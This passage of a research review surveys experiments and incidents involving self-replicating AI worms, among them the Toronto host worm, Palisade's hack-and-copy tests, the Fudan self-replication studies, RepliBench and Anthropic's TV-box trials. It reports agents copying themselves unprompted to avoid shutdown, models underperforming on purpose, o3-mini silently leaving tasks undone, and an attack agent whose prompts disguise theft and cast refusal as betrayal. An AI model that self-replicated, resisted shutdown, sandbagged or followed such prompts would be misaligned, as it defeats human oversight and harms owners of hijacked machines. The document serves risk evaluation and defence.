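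### Flaws published after the model's training

A language model knows little about flaws published after its training. If a host worm could use only the flaws its model had learned about, it would gradually become outdated, much as WannaCry did. Guan and colleagues tested this with a model from 2025 and three of the 33 machines, on which they had planted flaws published in April and May 2026.

The worm gained administrator rights on these machines in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), compared with 32% of attempts on the other 30 machines, counted the same way. The researchers had put public information about the new flaws in a collection of documents that the worm could search. For the two Linux flaws, a single document with public instructions was enough for the worm to succeed in 28 of 40 attempts.

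The result fits the argument that small models mainly lack knowledge. With good instructions, the worm did better on flaws that were not in its model's training data than on most of the older ones. But the researchers had gathered the documents beforehand, so the test did not measure how quickly a worm could find and use such information by itself. Guan and colleagues say that the worm could use a new flaw within hours of its publication. That is plausible, but human attackers were also exploiting one of these three flaws within ten hours of its disclosure.

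### Running the model on a victim's machine

The most striking claim about the Toronto worm is that it can run entirely on stolen computing power. The evidence comes from two separate experiments, because the researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 networks running at once.

In the main runs, the five machines labelled as having GPUs did not actually have them. All the copies used the shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the imitation company. The worm still had to take over machines and start copies, but did not have to install the language model. Guan and colleagues argue that using the shared pool did not inflate the number of infections, since the worm can fall back on an earlier GPU if it fails to set up a new one. They acknowledge that it may have made the spread look faster. A real worm that started with one GPU could be slowed down while many copies waited for answers.

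The arrangement also means that they did not directly test their conclusion that the worm has no central point a defender could shut down. In the main runs, each copy's questions travelled back through its ancestors to the first infected machine, and from there to the shared GPUs, so disconnecting that first machine would presumably have stopped all the copies. The design allows for independent groups of copies, each with its own model, but these runs did not include any.

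In the second experiment, the researchers attached real GPUs to the five machines and gave the worm administrator rights from the start, to see whether it could install the model. In 68.8% of 32 attempts, the worm copied itself, got the model running on the GPU and started a new copy that used it. It started an ordinary copy, which relied on a model elsewhere, in 93.8% of the same attempts, so installing the model was the less reliable part.

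The results make a self-sustaining worm look feasible. But no run showed the complete cycle, in which the worm breaks into a GPU machine, installs its model there and uses it to attack the next machine.

### Palisade's test: copying the model itself

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, had published a demonstration of that cycle about four weeks earlier, on much easier targets. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could break into a server, copy a whole language model onto it and start the model there. The copy would have its own parameters, or weights, and would not depend on the machine it came from.

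Most of the tests used two containers, which are isolated compartments on one computer. The agent ran in one, and the other held a small web application with a single flaw. The application also contained the login details for its own machine, which real applications rarely do. The agent received the target's address and an instruction to break in and copy the model. It had to find the flaw, get the login details and take control, then transfer the model (about 119 gigabytes for the largest) and start it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

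The researchers told the agents to do all this, so the experiment tested whether they could do it, not whether they would try without being told. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals giving such instructions than about an AI system spreading on its own.

Air and colleagues used open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which needs two large GPUs, succeeded in 9 of 47 runs, or 19%. The newer and smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs only one GPU and succeeded in 16 of 48, or 33%. These counts leave out runs in which the model refused to take part, which is reasonable for an open-weight model because an attacker can retrain it to stop refusing. The larger model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so only 7% of all its runs ended with a working copy.

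In the best-known result, the success rate of Anthropic's Claude models rose from 6% for a model released in May 2025 to 81% for one released in February 2026. The table shows how many runs reached each stage, again without refusals.

| Stage reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
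| Transferred the model's weights | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Got an answer from the copy | 2 (6%) | 6 (16%) | 29 (81%) |

Opus 4 already took control of the target every time, so the target was too easy to show any progress in hacking. The improvement came entirely in the work after the break-in: moving very large files, installing the right software and getting a language model to run on an unfamiliar machine. System administrators do similar work legitimately, and developers have good commercial reasons to make their models better at it, so the ability is likely to keep growing even if nobody trains a model to attack anything.

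OpenAI's models also improved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, produced one in 12 of 36 runs. It refused in another 46 runs, and counting those refusals as failures lowers its success rate to 15%. Refusals should arguably count for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since an attacker cannot retrain it.

"Self-replication" does not quite describe the Claude and GPT results. These models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install instead. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, it produced a working copy of Qwen. The 81% figure therefore applies to one hop at most, because the much less capable Qwen would carry out the next attack. Air and colleagues use the Claude and GPT figures mainly to estimate what open-weight models may achieve as they catch up.

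### From one copy to the next

To test longer chains, Air and colleagues saved the exact state of a machine on which an agent had installed Qwen, then had that copy attack a new target with a different flaw. The second hop succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%) and the third in 6 of 94 (6%), with no refusals. Most failures came after the copy had taken control of the target, which it did in well over 90% of runs at both hops. The copy then often failed to hand over to the second agent, which was supposed to install the model, or to finish the installation.

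At a 9% success rate, a copy would need about 11 attempts to reach a reproduction number of one, and at 6% it would need about 16. A successful replication takes between 30 minutes and an hour, so a copy might manage 11 attempts in half a day if each took about as long. It would also need enough machines with powerful GPUs and weaknesses it could use. Palisade offers a public simulator of how such copies might spread. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes the simulator as an extrapolation to the real world.

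Air and colleagues then ran a chain outside the containers, using Qwen3.6-27B on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave the agent in Canada one instruction and did not intervene again. It broke into the American machine, installed its own model and harness there, passed on the instruction and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the machine in Finland, and the next copy did the same to the one in India. The three targets had different flaws, and the instruction included no attack code for any of them. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it there, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

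The researchers had stored the address of the next machine on each one beforehand, so the agents did not have to search for targets. Air and colleagues report one complete chain but do not say how many they attempted, so the result shows that a model can spread through three successive break-ins, but not how often it would succeed.

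## Measuring the separate abilities without building a worm

In Palisade's tests of the Claude models, the scores for individual steps rose before the score for the whole task did. Opus 4.5 rarely produced a working copy, but it could usually transfer the model and start it. That was in November 2025, three months before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which Air and colleagues found could usually complete the whole task. Tracking the steps would have given some warning of that jump, more than counting only working copies would have.

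Early warning is the best reason to measure abilities separately. Air and colleagues took their step scores from complete runs, but a researcher can also test each step without joining the steps. One test might require an agent to take control of a server, and another might require it to install a language model on a server it already controls. Nobody has to write a program that does both and then starts again from the new machine, so no finished worm gets out if someone steals the test files or the containment fails.

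Separate tests are also easier to repeat. The Toronto researchers needed 15 week-long runs and 30 GPUs for their main results on one model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on work with more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, and the institute normally repeats each task ten times per model. The institute can run the same tasks on each new model and compare the scores. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, grades models by levels of copying and persistence in a command-line set-up that other researchers can reproduce.

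### How a task becomes a set of scores

Few agents complete a long attack, and a run that fails at the first step provides no data on the later ones. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this by dividing a task into milestones, events that have to happen in a fixed order. For each milestone, they set up a machine as if all the earlier steps had succeeded, started the agent there several times, and recorded how often it reached the next milestone.

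A program can check whether a file has arrived or a server responds, but such checks can pass runs that didn't complete the task. *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, a web page that collects earlier assessments of self-replication, quotes OpenAI's February 2025 findings on its o3-mini model. OpenAI inspected every run that had passed and found that the model had silently left major parts of each task undone. It concluded that o3-mini did not reach even "medium risk" for abilities such as copying itself out of the company's control.

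To set a threshold, evaluators have to decide what chance of a complete attack they would tolerate and how sure they want to be. Both are judgements about acceptable harm that testing can't settle. Together they determine how many test runs are needed, which is often more than people expect. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each run would still fail ten runs in a row about 60% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that the risk is low.

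### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench to apply step-by-step testing to self-replication. Its 20 tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. For example, an agent may have to pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider.

On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The published trend leaves out the other nine tasks, and its average combines stages with very different success rates. The five best models of the third quarter of 2025 did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto a machine and keep their access. Because a model needs to complete every stage, the institute judged that replication was unlikely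 to succeed in the real world, where the model would also have to avoid detection. It added that the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones.

That judgement needs updating, because by February 2026 Opus 4.6 had largely overcome the difficulty of installing a copy, at least on Palisade's easy targets.

RepliBench also includes the steps a model would take to pay for its own computers. A host worm steals its computers, so it does not need a bank account or an identity check. A model could therefore fail all the financial tasks and still be able to run a worm. Any list of milestones has this problem, because an agent may reach the goal in a way the evaluators did not think of.

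The scores are also reliable only if the model is trying to do well. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can deliberately underperform when told to. It searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for models reasoning about underperforming without being told to and found none, though in a few cases a model noticed it was in a test and acted differently.

### The Fudan experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai thought that testing the steps separately had made leading models look safer than they were. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they told an agent to start a new copy of itself on the machine where it was running. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues made the task harder by requiring the copy to run in a separate container.

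Earlier evaluators had asked agents to install a different model, such as the small Mistral-7B. Pan and colleagues required the agent to copy its own weights and harness, leaving a second agent that would keep working if somebody shut down the first. They ran the whole sequence from the beginning each time and used four milestones to record how far failed runs got: logging in to the target, transferring the files, starting the model and starting the agent.

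They tested 32 open-weight models ten times each, with a time limit of 40 minutes or two hours depending on the model's size. A run succeeded if the model and the agent were both running on the target and the new agent answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The best two, Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, succeeded in seven runs out of ten. With so few runs, the true rate for either could be from about 35% to 93%. But even one success shows that the ability exists, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which can run on an ordinary personal computer, succeeded three times.

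Pan and colleagues gave the agents login details, so they did not have to break in. A login service then supplied a fresh container, and the scripts for starting the model were already among the agent's own files. The researchers left some necessary software off the installation list, so the agents had to notice what was missing. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether an agent can install software on a machine it is allowed to use. A year later, Palisade added the step of breaking in.

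Pan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluators had failed to draw out the full abilities of the models they tested. The Fudan harness prompts the model to write down what it understands, what it still lacks and what it has learned, and to plan three steps ahead. But the researchers could not have Google's or OpenAI's leading models copy themselves, because outsiders cannot get the weights. They also changed the task, so the experiment does not show how much the harness contributed. Their better argument is that the models they tested ranked well below OpenAI's o1 on many public leaderboards. If weaker models can complete the whole sequence, it is hard to believe that stronger ones cannot, whatever their scores on the separate steps.

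Pan and colleagues also report cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute later reported no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as spontaneous, since Pan and colleagues had designed the scenario around the threat of a shutdown.

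An agent can also copy itself without gaining anything. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent faces termination and has to keep its service available. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct copied itself in 80% of runs and Mistral-Small-3.1 in all of them, but neither ever completed the escape, so scoring only the copying would have overrated both models.

### Why step scores do not simply multiply

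Suppose an attack has four steps, and an agent succeeds at each one half the time. If the agent gets one try at each step and the results are independent, multiplying the scores correctly gives its chance of completing the attack, which is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If the agent can instead try each step up to three times without losing its earlier progress, the same scores give it a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of getting past each step. Its chance of completing the attack is then 0.875⁴, or about 59%.

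The effect of retries depends on how much progress each failure destroys. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, compare two extremes. Let p be a small chance of success at each of k steps, and let B be the total number of attempts, counting every try at a single step. As long as the overall risk stays low and B is large, the chance of finishing is roughly

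B × pᵏ, if every failure sends the agent back to the start;

(B × p)ᵏ ÷ k!, if the agent keeps every step it has completed.

For a four-step attack, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published result from Phuong and colleagues, who tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. From these 40 failures per model, Phuong and colleagues estimated a 97.5% probability that the chance of completing the task in a single trial was below 1 in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before evaluators could no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing was at most 1 in 100. They found that the limit is 185 attempts if every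 failure erases the agent's progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps it.

A host worm is closer to the second case, where a failure doesn't erase earlier progress. If it takes over a machine and then fails to start a copy there, it still controls the machine and can try again. The copies of the Toronto worm even shared the passwords they had found. Because worms can keep their progress, it is very hard to rule one out by testing its steps. To show that a four-step attack has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 test runs without a success if failures erase progress, and about 16 million if they don't.

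Dependence between steps causes a separate error. Suppose that half of all target machines run software that the agent knows well, and that it completes every step on those machines and none on the others. Each step then has a 50% success rate, and so does the whole attack, but multiplying the rates for four steps would give 6%. Retries would not help this agent, because it would keep failing on the same machines.

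The results for PenForge, an AI system that tests the security of websites and other software, look much like this. According to *PenForge* (2026), it made five attempts at each of 40 targets and succeeded in 41 of the 200 attempts, or 20.5%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, five attempts would break into about 68% of the targets. PenForge broke into 12, or 30%. It succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts against those 12 and in none against the other 28. An average over many targets doesn't show this pattern, so evaluators need to publish the results for each target as well.

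Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the exact overall success rate if each step's rate is measured only on runs that reached that step. Opus 4 took control of Palisade's target in 36 of 36 runs, transferred the model in 8 of those, started it in 4 of the 8 and got an answer in 2 of the 4. The product is 2 in 36, the 6% that Air and colleagues reported. But measuring the rates this way requires running the whole attack, and evaluators use prepared machines to avoid doing that.

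An agent that starts on a prepared machine avoids the effects of its own earlier mistakes, but it also lacks whatever it would have learned on the way there. Its score can be too high or too low as a result, and tests that start from prepared machines cannot show which. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

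### The model or the harness

A step test measures a model inside a particular harness, and the same model may do much better in another. Guan and colleagues present their worm as a challenge to four earlier evaluations, by Wan and colleagues (2024), Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), Chen and colleagues (2025) and Wallace and colleagues (2026), which had found that language models were not capable enough to carry out the most serious attacks. According to Guan and colleagues, Wan's and Rodriguez's groups tested their models on isolated hacking puzzles, using a simple harness in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the worst that open-weight models could do by training them further in the relevant field, not by building them a better harness.

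The Toronto model copied itself reliably only with prewritten tools, so it would probably have done badly on a copying test that gave it only a command line.

The contradiction with the earlier evaluations is less direct than Guan and colleagues suggest. Chen and colleagues rated all 17 of their models as low risk for cyberattacks because none completed an attack against state-of-the-art defences, whereas the machines in the Toronto network had no defensive software. Wan and colleagues published in 2024, and the Toronto worm used a model from 2025, so part of the difference may come from better models. Guan and colleagues also give no results for their own model in a simple harness. They have shown that a low score on isolated puzzles does not rule out a worm, but not that the harness, rather than the model, is the "binding constraint".

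Better evidence comes from comparisons outside the Toronto project. On SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, the UK AI Security Institute compared the best model in a minimal harness with the best agent built by outside developers. In late 2024, the elaborate harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed, though the institute could not tell whether newer models need less help or the benchmark has become too easy to show a difference. Guan and colleagues cite a study by Singer and colleagues (2026), whose agents succeeded in 37 of 40 test networks after the researchers rebuilt the harness around the stages of an attack. They also cite Wei and colleagues (2026), who improved a 32-billion-parameter model by more than 40% with only eight GPU-hours of work, including further training. Evaluators who try only a better harness or only further training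 can miss abilities that the other would reveal.

The UK AI Security Institute had conceded part of this objection before the Toronto worm appeared, writing in its trends report that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do. A low score is therefore valid only until somebody builds a better harness. With an open-weight model, this can happen long after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw downloaded copies. Evaluators could retest older open-weight models whenever harnesses improve.

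But a good attack harness is also a large part of a host worm, which is why Guan and colleagues withheld much of theirs. Pan and colleagues published the full design of their harness to make safety testing more transparent, and they describe it as generic, with no features designed for dangerous tasks. A harness strong enough to answer the Toronto objection would not fit that description, and attackers would have reason to steal it.

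## Studying real networks, and whether laboratory spread predicts theirs

In a real office, some machines have no weakness that a worm can find. Internal barriers may keep the receptionist's computer from reaching the payroll server, security software stops suspicious programs, and staff complain when a machine slows down. But every machine in the Toronto worm's network had a planted weakness, the network was flat (it had no internal barriers), and nobody defended it. Palisade's researchers told their agents which machines to attack, so the agents did not have to find a victim. The group chats in the AgentWorm tests had no human members who might have asked what the agents were doing.

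The researchers had reasons for these choices. If a worm fails on a machine with a planted weakness, they know exactly what it missed, and a worm that never leaves its first machine produces no data about later generations. But all of these choices help the worm, so the results are closer to an upper limit on how far that worm could spread than to a forecast.

An attack on an American retailer in September 2026 shows some of what the closed tests leave out. In *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, the security company Symantec describes intruders who had got into a web server and were typing commands by hand, with errors. Security software stopped every malicious program they tried. The next day they submitted long, error-free scripts that a language model appears to have written, and within minutes they were collecting passwords and moving to other machines. People directed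 this attack, so it was not a worm, but a test on an undefended network could not have shown the software's success on the first day or the attackers' recovery on the second. Symantec says it has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May 2026, most of them from September.

Live systems are worth studying because they already have attackers, defenders and careless owners. Nobody can responsibly release a worm on the Internet to see how far it spreads. Some researchers, including the UK AI Security Institute, have given an agent Internet access during tests, but that puts strangers' machines within the agent's reach. It is safer to set up a decoy and record who attacks it, or to survey how people have configured their machines.

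### Decoys and surveys

A decoy, or honeypot, is a machine that looks like a worthwhile target and records everything visitors do. It has no real users, so almost anyone who contacts it is looking for targets or attacking it.

It is hard to tell an AI agent from an ordinary attack program. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) used prompt injection to distinguish them. They set up a decoy that offered a remote login and planted instructions in its replies, which a conventional program ignores but a language model may follow. They also measured response times, since a person usually takes longer to answer than a model does. In about three months the decoy recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents, or about one in a million. That count is now mainly of historical interest, and the method would have missed any agent that did not follow the instructions.

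More recent decoys pose as AI services. Running a language model costs money, so attackers look for models left open to the Internet and use them for free, a practice known as LLMjacking. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes one such decoy, which received more than 113,000 requests in a month. About 23% of the traffic consisted of attempts to find or exploit AI systems, and the final week saw 175 active attempts to hijack the model.

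These totals do not show how many attackers or successful attacks there were, because one scanning program can send thousands of requests. Anyone can also forge the label that identifies the program sending a request. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes requests labelled as coming from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. To check the label, Zenity sent real Codex traffic to its own servers and compared the structure of the requests, then concluded that the label was accurate.

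A decoy on the public Internet also records only the attackers who come to it, so it would probably miss a host worm that spread inside one company or a prompt worm that passed between agents in a private chat.

Researchers can survey a worm's possible victims by scanning public addresses and counting the machines that have a particular program or setting. According to the security company Sysdig, independent researchers have found about 175,000 publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, in more than 130 countries. Researchers can survey the settings of agent platforms such as OpenClaw in a similar way.

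The Ollama count suggests that attackers have plenty of other people's models to choose from. It doesn't show how powerful the machines are, whether anyone has attacked them, or whether an attacker could get from the model to the rest of the machine. Some of the 175,000 may themselves be decoys, since a good decoy looks like a server carelessly left exposed. An outside scan also cannot detect machines behind a company's firewall, where a host worm might do most of its spreading.

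### The agent that Symantec's decoy recorded

In the summer of 2026, a Symantec decoy posing as an unprotected AI service received the complete working instructions of an attack agent. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the operators apparently mistook the decoy for a real model and expected it to carry out the instructions. Symantec published its analysis on 21 October.

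The agent's software searches the Internet for exposed models. When it finds one, it sends the model a goal, instructions and descriptions of about 74 tools. The model is supposed to plan the attack and choose the tools, while the agent's software uses them against other victims. The tools cover scanning for targets, breaking into websites through common software, stealing databases and passwords, and controlling a network of hijacked machines. The instructions allow up to 100,000 steps without human approval. A setting the operators called "Skynet" directs the model to keep finding and infecting machines and to install cryptocurrency-mining programs on them.

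The operators also expected some models to refuse. Part of the text presents stealing passwords as routine programming work, and another part gives the model the role of a devoted companion for whom refusing would be a betrayal.

The decoy recorded more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were scans, attempts to use stolen access keys, or searches for exposed configuration files, and only a tiny fraction revealed the agent. A day after the instructions arrived, a different address sent the model a request to decode a hidden command that installs mining software.

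Infosecurity Magazine notes that the decoy did not execute the attacker's tools, and Markovic reports that it did not run the mining script either. The recording is therefore good evidence of what the operators wanted the agent to do, but it does not show that the agent ever broke into anything. This problem is hard to avoid, because a decoy giving useful attack plans would help attack strangers, while one giving useless plans would not reveal how well the agent works with a cooperative model.

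Symantec found only known techniques in the instructions. It was more concerned that the operators had combined them in an agent that needs only a goal, which lowers the skill required for a broad attack. Sysdig had seen something similar on 12 June 2026, when an attacker used an exposed model as the "brain" of an automated hacking tool.

The published descriptions of Symantec's agent mention mining programs and hijacked machines, but not copies of the agent itself. On that evidence, it is not a host worm. It shares one of the Toronto worm's advantages, since it runs its model at somebody else's expense, but it does so without needing to install a model anywhere.

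### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) is about a host worm that would run on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman work in Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and published the report on 12 October. The report concerns real products, but it describes laboratory experiments, not a worm found in people's homes.

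The first experiment tested whether such devices have enough computing power. According to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided one model, Gemma 4 26B, among them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of calls to its model for each target, and 200 replies of that length would take about six days.

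The second experiment tested whether a small model could get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, ranging from small developer boards to Macs and large servers.

For the third, the researchers set up eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud, cut off from everything else, and put an agent on one of them. The agent had to find another device, transfer a model to it, start the model and repeat the process from there. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

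Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the devices. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. No model in the test was both small enough to run on the devices and able to manage the whole process.

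Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close soon. They write that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already complete many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they should match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. This forecast is about a simplified test, and a worm would also have to run at a useful speed on the devices it infected.

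The simulated devices also had no password protection on a maintenance port. Scripps News reports that the researchers acknowledge this made the results a best case for the worm. But some real TV boxes leave the factory with the same port open, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the work. Kimwolf, a conventional network of hijacked devices, has infected more than two million devices, most of them off-brand TV boxes.

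Centrum.cz also reports Anthropic's estimate that a fleet of about Kimwolf's size could hold 133,000 copies of a model, which matches two million boxes at 15 boxes per copy. Together, the copies would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. So the worm would be very widespread but very slow. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infections to double over days, and think the worm would be hard to shut down because it has no central point.

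One result suggests that a worm could improve as it spreads. When copies of the 9-billion-parameter model inherited notes from earlier attempts, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. If inherited notes also help outside this experiment, a test that covers only the first generation could underestimate how well later ones perform. AgentWorm's direct messages, by contrast, weakened at each hop because each agent paraphrased them.

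### Whether an AI worm is already at large

Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had not yet seen a full rogue replicator, meaning a model that spreads and keeps itself running without human control. The agents that Symantec and Sysdig observed used exposed models to plan attacks, which differs from spreading copies of themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reports that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems of several agents. Such systems could become part of a worm, but an agent can attack machines for weeks without copying itself.

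None of this confirms an AI worm outside a laboratory, but the lack of a confirmed case is not strong evidence that none exists. Few people inspect their TV boxes, and most people whose devices were part of Kimwolf did not know it. A fast worm that crashed machines, as Morris's did, would be hard to overlook, but a slow one that did little besides copy itself might go unnoticed for a long time.

### The sceptics and the researchers

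Many practitioners accept the laboratory results but doubt that such worms are the main danger. One of them, Watkins, told Live Science that copying a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network". Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's monitored network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic, and the most powerful models need too many resources to spread this way. He expects criminals to use agents to speed up the attacks they already carry out, which fits the attack on the retailer well.

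Mousicos (2026), in *AI Worms*, quotes Mitchell Spicer, a co-founder of Revelion AI, who holds a similar view. He worries less about how fast a worm spreads than about AI making it cheaper to find weaknesses and new targets. Guan and colleagues make a similar argument about cost, so the two sides agree more than the headlines suggest.

Watkins is probably right that a leading model is too large to spread unnoticed through a well-monitored company, but an attacker doesn't need to move a leading model. The Toronto worm used a model that fits on one GPU, and its copies on weaker machines sent their questions to a model elsewhere. Zhou and Freeman add that a worm could download its model again from a public website instead of carrying it from victim to victim. Symantec's agent avoids the problem entirely by leaving the stolen model where it is.

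His point about detection is harder to answer. A download of several gigabytes is unusual for a TV box, and Anthropic itself suggests that Internet providers could look for such traffic. Guan and colleagues did not design their worm to hide, cover its tracks or reduce its traffic, to avoid making it more useful to criminals. As tested, it would probably be conspicuous on a monitored network. A criminal could try to make it harder to detect, but the experiment can't show how well that would work.

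Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Scripps News that people could stop a runaway AI by turning off the equipment, because it runs on electricity. He also objects that Anthropic's proposed defences leave most of the work to device makers and Internet providers, and he wants AI developers to be liable for the harm their products cause.

Schneier is right that every infected device can be unplugged, but somebody first has to find the infected devices and persuade their owners to act. Shoch and Hupp had trouble with this in a single building, where some machines running worm segments were behind locked doors. A worm in two million homes would be much harder to clear up, especially if cleaned devices kept the same open port. Schneier also says that owners of many cheap devices can only throw them away, because the makers provide no way to fix them.

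### From success rates to a reproduction number

The dispute is partly about quantities. An outbreak grows if the reproduction number, R, is above one, and a simple estimate of it is

R = n × v × b × c

where n is the number of attempts an infected machine makes, v is the share of targets that are vulnerable, b is the chance of breaking into a vulnerable target, and c is the chance of starting a working copy after breaking in.

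Guan and colleagues report that 44% of the Toronto worm's break-in attempts succeeded, and it started a copy on 88% of the machines it took over. If every target is vulnerable, three attempts give

R = 3 × 1 × 0.44 × 0.88 ≈ 1.16

so the outbreak grows. If only one target in ten is vulnerable, each attempt leads to about 0.039 new infections, and the worm needs about 26 attempts to reach R = 1.

The counts for the individual Toronto machines imply a break-in rate of 34%, not 44%. At that rate, three attempts per infected machine give an R of 0.90, so the same outbreak dies out. The table shows about how many attempts each infected machine would have to make for R to reach 1. The last row uses Palisade's second hop, where 9% of attempts produced a working copy.

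| Rates used | All targets vulnerable | One in ten | One in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, 44% × 88% | 2.6 | 26 | 258 |
| Toronto, 34% × 88% | 3.3 | 33 | 334 |
| Palisade, 9% for both steps | 11 | 111 | 1,111 |

The share of vulnerable targets matters far more than the disagreement over the break-in rate. Closed tests cannot measure this share, because the researchers set it to 100% when they planted the weaknesses. A survey can help to estimate it, but some of the exposed programs it finds may be on machines that this worm could not break into.

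The number of attempts a copy makes depends on how long it survives. The Toronto worm made about 66 attempts per run, or roughly three for each infected machine. Many copies started late in the week and all of them shared a limited number of GPUs, so copies of a real worm might make more. But if each copy needed 26 attempts, it would have to run for much longer before somebody noticed and removed it.

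These figures are only an illustration, since multiplying the four factors treats them as independent, and they affect one another in several ways:

- **Repeated targets.** A machine can only become infected once. Three attempts on three different machines produce 1.16 infections on average, but three attempts on the same machine produce at most one, and about 0.77 on average if each has the same independent chance.
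- **Maintenance.** A company that fixes most of its machines has probably fixed the easy weaknesses first. The share of vulnerable machines and the chance of breaking into the remaining ones then fall together.
- **Defenders.** Failed attacks can raise alarms. A worm with a low break-in rate makes more noise for each success, so defenders may remove it before it has made many attempts.
- **Shared discoveries.** When one copy finds a password that works elsewhere, it raises the other copies' chances. The Toronto run with the leaked password file spread much faster for this reason.

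An average also doesn't show where the vulnerable machines are. Suppose one machine in ten is vulnerable across the whole Internet, but these machines are concentrated in a tenth of all companies. If a worm got into one of those companies, every machine around it would be vulnerable, so it could spread through the whole company even though we would expect it to die out based on the average. It would then have trouble reaching the next such company. In the 1980s, Fred Cohen measured how users shared programs and found a similar unevenness, with a few users doing most of the sharing.

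Researchers also can't calculate R from the final number of infections in a closed test. Every infected machine except the first has exactly one source, so the average number of new infections per infected machine over a whole run is always slightly below one. In the Toronto runs it was about 0.95, even though the worm reached most of the network. To estimate R, researchers would have to look at the early part of each run, before the worm began running out of easy targets.

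### Two simulated outbreaks

Simulations can include many more agents or machines than a laboratory can attack, but their results depend on assumptions about which ones interact. *Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs. Each agent ran the image-reading model LLaVA-1.5 and kept a small store of pictures. In each pair, one agent chose a picture from its store and asked a question about it, and the other answered and stored the picture. The researchers gave one agent a picture with tiny changes that made agents produce harmful output and made them more likely to choose that picture again. The picture spread exponentially from that agent to almost all the others.

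Gu and colleagues also worked out when such an outbreak would stop. Let β be the chance that an infected agent passes on the infection when it is the one asking, and γ the chance that it recovers in a given round. An agent asks in half the rounds on average and stays infected for about 1/γ rounds, so early in the outbreak

R = (β ÷ 2) × (1 ÷ γ) = β ÷ 2γ

and the infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, for example, R is 4. A defence could lower β by making models resist the picture, or raise γ by removing it from agents' memories sooner.

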